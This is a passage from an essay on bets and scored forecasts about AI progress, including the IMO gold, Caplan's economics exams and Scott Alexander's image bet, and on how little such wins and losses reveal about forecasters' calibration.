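Christiano said Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if AI won, and he himself would earn an eighth of a bit if it didn't. He expected Yudkowsky to want to claim more than a factor of two if AI won, and invited him to state a higher figure in advance. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated the prediction as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had believed 40% and published it, the result would have counted 5 to 1 in his favor.

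Before the 2025 contest, Christiano used the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to post detailed rules for conceding his bet. The AI had to exist before the contest, finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and earn its medal with complete solutions. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that a model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold, and that the Olympiad's graders had marked Google's solutions. These results satisfy Christiano's rules. Manifold required one of the two men to acknowledge a success before it would pay out on "yes", and it resolved its market that December.

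Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought the event unlikely. Yudkowsky's 16% earns a Brier score of 0.84² = 0.71 and Christiano's 8% earns 0.92² = 0.85, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. Soon after the bet, play-money traders on Manifold gave AI a much better chance than either man did. One trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and thought it was a good deal, although another noticed that the market behaved oddly at first.

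The result also depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. With one more hard problem on the exam, the same models might have missed gold and Christiano would have won. In 2022 he had written that he would update less if AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

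### Six economics exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that AI would not do well in Caplan's exams. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm. Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and saw no reason to think AI was an exception.

Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets at least five As, counting an A- as an A. If Barnett suspects unfair marking, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam with an older one. If this removes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

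Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A that tied the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan writes in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he first suspected the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, but knowledgeable friends told him it had not. Barnett had also marked GPT-4's answers and given them an A. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model then scored 74 out of 90 on an exam from autumn 2023.

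Caplan did not publish a credence when he made the bet, but he later described what he had expected: a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an equal mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam in 2029 had an even chance of an A, independently of the others, the chance of at least five As would be

(6 + 1)/2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%.

After GPT-4's result, he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning "via luck". His implied probability that AI would pass had risen from about 11% to 85–90% in three months, one of the largest revisions any of these bettors has published. An AI must get an A on about nine exams in ten to have that good a chance of five As.

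Caplan still did not concede. By the formula for conceding early, giving up a 12.5% chance of winning a bet with $1,000 at stake costs $125 in expected value. He also had an unusual reason to wait, because Barnett had paid his $500 at the start and, as Caplan noted, inflation was eroding the value of what he might have to repay. In July 2023 Caplan wrote on Bet On It that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. Traders in one Manifold market later gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

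Caplan entered this bet with a perfect record, according to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). One of his readers had pointed out that such a record might not help here. If 95% of new technologies disappoint, someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is obvious. That person would be perfectly calibrated at 95% but unable to tell a promising technology from a poor one.

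### Five pictures

Scott Alexander's bet began with a weakness of DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. When someone asked for a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected this problem to go away within a few months. A commenter called Vitor thought fixing it would require a real understanding of meaning, and offered to bet.

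They chose five descriptions, including a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. For each one the best available model would produce ten images. Alexander would win if, for at least three descriptions, one of the ten was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Scenes correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then the data-labelling company Surge AI |
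| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern, the agreed judge |

In September 2022, three months into the three-year bet, Alexander announced that he had won. Readers protested, Surge AI's staff ruled against him, and he agreed to wait. By June 2025 ChatGPT 4o could draw all five scenes at the first attempt, according to Astral Codex Ten.

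Scott Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of a few months was wrong. Other people were also too optimistic. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder in 2023. Traders elsewhere put the chance at 62%. DALL-E 3 got two scenes right, one fewer than the bet required.

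Gary Marcus's *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* grants that Alexander won on the specifics but disputes that AI had therefore mastered the general skill of combining parts into a whole. Surge AI had also wondered whether it had, since the descriptions were not very detailed. Alexander tried a harder description, with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper headline, and 4o could not get it quite right. The bet is good evidence about whether AI could produce the five pictures, but somewhat weaker evidence about the argument that led to it.

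### Which way the errors run

People who made forecasts in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold medal, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Christiano said in 2025 that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks he knew well, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first answer had kept his final estimate low.

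But forecasters don't always err in the same direction. They expected the image generators too soon, and two of the seven milestones in the Barnett–Besiroglu bet, the dishwasher robot and the nearly faultless Tesla, still haven't clearly arrived. People can also overcorrect. In December 2024 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts for the end of 2025 that were too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she registered her forecasts, OpenAI announced a jump on it from about 2% to 24%.

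Her median forecast was that the top score on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmarks would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. It had reached 174 by November. This time she slightly underestimated the rise, so correcting her forecasts for the previous year's bias would have made them worse.

No bet on economic growth has reached its deadline, and the longest ones run into the 2040s. The closest to a result is Remmelt Ellen's bet with Marcus that the AI market will crash. Ellen wins if at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, and Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. A fall in share prices does not count. A reader of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that both AI companies had already earned too much for Ellen to win.

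Revenue forecasts have also been too low. Cotra expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $17 billion in December 2025, but it was $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from a low starting figure of $4.5 billion in the survey she used. If the true figure for 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion, as a friend of hers estimated, the same growth rate would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low. However, money can move to AI companies from other businesses without the economy growing any faster, so MacAskill's side could be right about AI revenue and still lose to Moll.

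The record of bets on imminent AGI and extinction is nearly empty. For extinction, it can show only one kind of error, because people must survive to settle the bet. The pessimist will therefore lose every extinction bet that is settled, even if pessimism was reasonable.

Survival is still some evidence. Suppose a pessimist gives the world a 50% chance of lasting until the deadline and an optimist gives it nearly 100%. If the world lasts, the result favours the optimist by about 2 to 1, as much as the Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano. If the pessimist had given the world only a 10% chance, the result would favour the optimist by about 10 to 1.

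### How little the wins and losses prove

Most of these bettors never published a probability when they made their bets, and the odds only set a limit on what they believed. Litt presumably gave AI less than a 25% chance. His loss is unremarkable if his estimate was 24%, but if it was 2%, the estimate was a serious mistake. Checking calibration requires grouping forecasts by their stated probabilities, and a range of 0–25% is too wide to fit into any useful group.

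People also bet on the questions where they think the other side is most wrong. Christiano complained of this after the Olympiad bet, calling it adverse selection. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 10% chance, when ten really have a 2% chance and ten have an 18% chance. About two of the 20 will happen, as the forecaster expects. But an opponent who can tell the groups apart will bet only on the ten likelier events. On average 1.8 of those will happen, while the forecaster expected one, so a forecaster who was well calibrated across all 20 will seem to have been wrong by nearly a factor of two.

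A bet on whether a milestone will arrive by a deadline can end early only if the milestone arrives. Suppose a hundred pairs of people bet in 2022, each pair on a different milestone, and each milestone has an even chance of arriving within ten years and is equally likely to arrive in any of those years. By 2026, about 20 milestones will have arrived, and short-timeline bettors will have won every settled bet, even though their opponents will have won about half of the hundred bets by 2032.

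The remedy is to count only bets whose deadlines have passed. That leaves four of the six, excluding Litt's bet and the longer of the Barnett–Besiroglu bets, which ended years early.

Three of those four bets depended on the same Olympiad medal. It decided Yudkowsky's bet and the bet with Vassar described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. It was also the second milestone in the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu had already conceded to Tomás B. The fourth bet was about images. If the four bets were independent and even, short-timeline bettors would have a 1/16 chance of winning them all by luck. Because the bets depended on only two separate events, the chance is 1/4.

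**Numbers.** The Olympiad question shows how slowly evidence builds up when both sides think an event is unlikely. Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano answered many independent questions of this kind, always with 16% and 8%, and that 16% was right. Each success would gain Yudkowsky one bit of credit, and each failure would cost him about 0.131 bits. On average he would gain

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits

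per question. To persuade an onlooker at 20 to 1 he would need log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, or about 87 questions. He has had one, and was lucky that it went his way. Even the 2-to-1 shift struck one reader as far too strong, because neither man had studied the question much. Christiano agreed that nobody was obliged to update that far.

The requirement is smaller if bettors differ more. Suppose we want to tell someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is right 60% of the time. We accept a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the 80% bettor and want an 80% chance of catching the 60% one. The number of independent bets required is

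(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 29.

We would reject the claim of 80% if the person won 19 or fewer of the 29 bets. Barnett and Caplan appear most often in the table, with five bets each. Barnett has two results, both from the same list of milestones, and Caplan has none.

More bets are needed if they share causes. If they come in groups of four, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, each bet carries 1/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 40%, of the information of an independent one, so the number needed rises from 29 to about 73. Even 73 results would measure only how often the bettor wins, and profit also depends on the odds. Someone who wins 60% of their bets at 4:1 in their favour does very well, but someone who wins 80% while risking $10 to gain $1 loses money.

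### Forecasts made without a stake

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems. Everyone answers the same questions, including dull ones that nobody would bet on, and gives a probability for each. The organisers score forecasts about events that did not happen as well as those that did.

The most useful results come from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts failed to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Four of these were about AI capabilities. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

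| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability was close to Christiano's, and the superforecasters' was much lower.

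Applying Christiano's arithmetic to each row gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. Their product is about 65 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 from his own bet. That figure is too high, because better language models drove all four results, so they were not independent. If the four were a single event, the ratio would be perhaps 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably somewhere between the two, so the four scored questions are stronger evidence about these two groups than any single bet is about the bettors.

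The finding also agrees with earlier work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters at Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. A list of winners and losers could not have shown who was best calibrated.

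Over all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. A two-person bet doesn't offer this benefit because it sets two forecasts against each other instead of combining them.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, asks experts for forecasts every month. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carried a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was settled with AI's help in November 2026.

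That does not make the 60% forecast wrong, since the experts thought the event more likely than not, but it happened surprisingly early. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months, and an expert who expected AI to improve steadily would have given those months even less. This looks like the familiar underestimate of AI in mathematics, but it comes from the field where forecasters had already been most wrong.

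LEAP repeats some questions, so it can also show how people change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months, experts and superforecasters both came to expect AI to have changed society more by 2040 than they had first forecast.

Metaculus' contests between professional forecasters and AI systems show roughly how many questions it takes to measure a difference in skill. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the questions given to the AI systems, and even samples of about that size leave wide margins of error. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the professionals a lead of 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 19, so they may not have been ahead at all. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead was 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 29. Ben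 Wilson reported in December that by summer 2026 it had shrunk to 0.26 points, a statistical tie. Most of these questions are about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, so the results measure AI systems' forecasting skill but provide little evidence about who can predict AI progress.

Scored forecasts are clearly a better source than bets for judging calibration. A bettor who wants to know how well calibrated they are could spend some spare evenings on a forecasting tournament and have more results in a year than all the bets in the table have produced since 2002. The football and election comparisons found no consistent advantage for real money, which weakens the usual objection that people without money at stake may not try hard. Even if a forecaster is careless, we learn more from their answer to a clear question than from a carefully made bet when we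 don't know the bettors' credences.

Neither source yet provides much evidence about dates for transformative AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next questions from that tournament settle in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
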